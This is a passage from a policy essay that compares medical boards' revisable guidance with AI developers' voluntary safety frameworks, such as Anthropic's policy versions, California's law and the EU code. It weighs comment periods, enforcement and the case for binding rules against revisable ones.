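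Anthropic already publishes outcomes for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company gave itself until January 1, 2027, to match outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. It met the goal on October 6 and archived the original wording with the result. It could treat the policy the same way with little extra work.

North Carolina's schedule did not provide for an early review when the pandemic changed practice. The European code has the best provision for early review, though it relies on the developer to decide that its own framework may be inadequate. Anthropic must analyze a risky new internal model within 30 days of recognizing that it is risky, but no comparable rule requires it to reopen its policy. Version 2.1 of the policy promised to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company moved to stronger safeguards, and version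 3.4 seems to have no equivalent.

**Comment periods.** North Carolina's board deleted words from its telemedicine statement after comments had closed, and later had to correct the result. Washington's medical commission takes comments for 28 days. Anthropic could not have held a 28-day comment period for each of its spring 2026 revisions, which came 27 days apart, but it could have combined them. An exception for emergencies would let urgent changes take effect first and receive comments afterwards. Anthropic does publish marked-up comparisons for several versions, and a similar comparison would have helped doctors in North Carolina spot the deletion.

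Washington's two medical boards were slow to withdraw telemedicine statements that a new law had overtaken. The European arrangement avoids part of this problem because a company can rely on the code only until an official standard is published. Disputes could still arise if a standard covers only part of what the code covers. Anthropic handles new laws by writing separate compliance documents, so its main policy does not have to match those laws. But California's duty to justify changes applies to the framework a developer publishes under the state's law, so a company could loosen a separate voluntary policy without giving the state a reason.

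**Enforcement.** California has gone further than a medical board can with a statement, by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. But a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to that duty. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less or write vaguely, and it lets them loosen a framework before explaining the change, as long as they explain it within 30 days.

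Other laws may enforce these texts indirectly, much as Marchant suggested that insurers could. In a document for investors, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, and US law penalizes material false statements in such documents. That gives the company a reason to describe the threshold accurately, but not to keep it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Professional boards issue guidance for thousands of colleagues and can take away their licenses. A developer that writes its own policy also has to follow it and judge whether it has done so. Anthropic has limited this conflict of interest by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a role, protecting employees who report breaches, and paying for a yearly outside check on whether it followed the main procedures. That check covers only compliance with the current policy, which the company's board of directors can still change.

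An outdated board statement also does less harm than an outdated AI policy would. Courts and boards can still apply the standard of care, which they have used for generations and which changes with practice even if nobody revises the statement. AI developers have no comparable tradition. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. If its policy went out of date, a court would have little established practice to fall back on.

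A board can learn from a steady flow of complaints about the many clinicians it licenses. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an AI regulator would see few cases and could not easily treat any one company as typical. Each company also holds most of the evidence about its own systems. Because there are so few companies, Meta's refusal to sign the European code leaves a much larger gap than one doctor's refusal to follow a board's guidance.

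The scale of the possible harm matters most. A board can correct a statement after a few patients have had bad prescriptions, and aviation regulators learn from individual crashes. Regulators cannot rely on learning this way about catastrophic risks, because the first serious failure might be irreversible. Guidance on these risks should therefore be revised in response to near misses and test results as well as accidents.

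AI changes so quickly that the two-year limit for a timely update is too lenient. Anthropic defined its research threshold in February 2026, revised the definition twice, and declared the threshold met in November. A statement that was two years out of date would have included none of these changes.

### The case for binding rules

The best argument for binding rules is that organizations may weaken rules they can revise just as those rules start to matter. Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back in February 2026, and 259 days later it announced that it had reached the threshold for its most demanding precautions. Boards have less reason to loosen their guidance under pressure, because it constrains other people's businesses more often than their own.

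The company's explanation also supports a binding rule. If a developer cannot safely stop alone because its competitors would overtake it, a law that stops all of them at once solves the problem in a way that no voluntary policy can. Anthropic accepts much of this. It writes in version 3.4 that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation on five points:

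- risk assessments;
- testing and audits;
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies;
- limits on how fast AI may improve itself;
- control of the overall pace of development.

An established developer may benefit from rules that smaller rivals find expensive, so his support is not proof that the rules would be good. But he was also proposing limits on his own company's main business.

Federal policy has relied on voluntary promises instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The boards' record gives little reason to expect that unenforced promises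 of review will be kept.

### The case for revisable guidance

If a legislature had copied Anthropic's research threshold into a statute in February 2026, every developer would have had to follow a definition with two meanings until lawmakers met again. Even an agency using ordinary rule-making would have needed months to correct it. Anthropic fixed the wording in 37 days, and it also fixed another problem it found in July.

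Binding text can also preserve mistakes, as when Washington's medical rules kept an obsolete allowance for foreign-trained doctors. Notice and comment do not always prevent mistakes, as with the Texas Medical Board's telephone rule. California's new law missed a serious type of incident in its first year, although lawmakers had drawn on an expert group's advice. Better drafting would not have prevented all of these errors, because some came from events nobody had foreseen.

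Guidance that people expect to change also encourages research. McCray and colleagues argue that people have little reason to investigate a question that a regulator has settled permanently. A scheduled review gives scientists and their funders a date to work toward. AI regulators badly need this research, because nobody yet knows which tests reliably predict dangerous behavior.

The two arguments mostly concern different parts of the same text. The boards' record suggests that procedural duties, such as reviewing the text on time, publishing the outcome, inviting comment and doing what the text promises, should be set in statute, where a developer cannot drop them. Definitions and test methods go out of date fastest, so they belong in a document that can be revised within weeks, preferably by someone other than a company that builds the models. Aviation offers a pattern, with one body to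 investigate and another to decide, but an independent body would need money and experts, and the companies employ many of the people who understand these systems best.

Until such a body exists, lawmakers could at least make it harder for a developer to loosen its policy than to tighten it. For example, a company might be allowed to tighten its policy immediately but have to give 28 days' notice before loosening it. Somebody would still have to decide whether each revision loosened or tightened the policy, and only two of Anthropic's eight revisions, versions 2.2 and 3.2, moved plainly in one direction.
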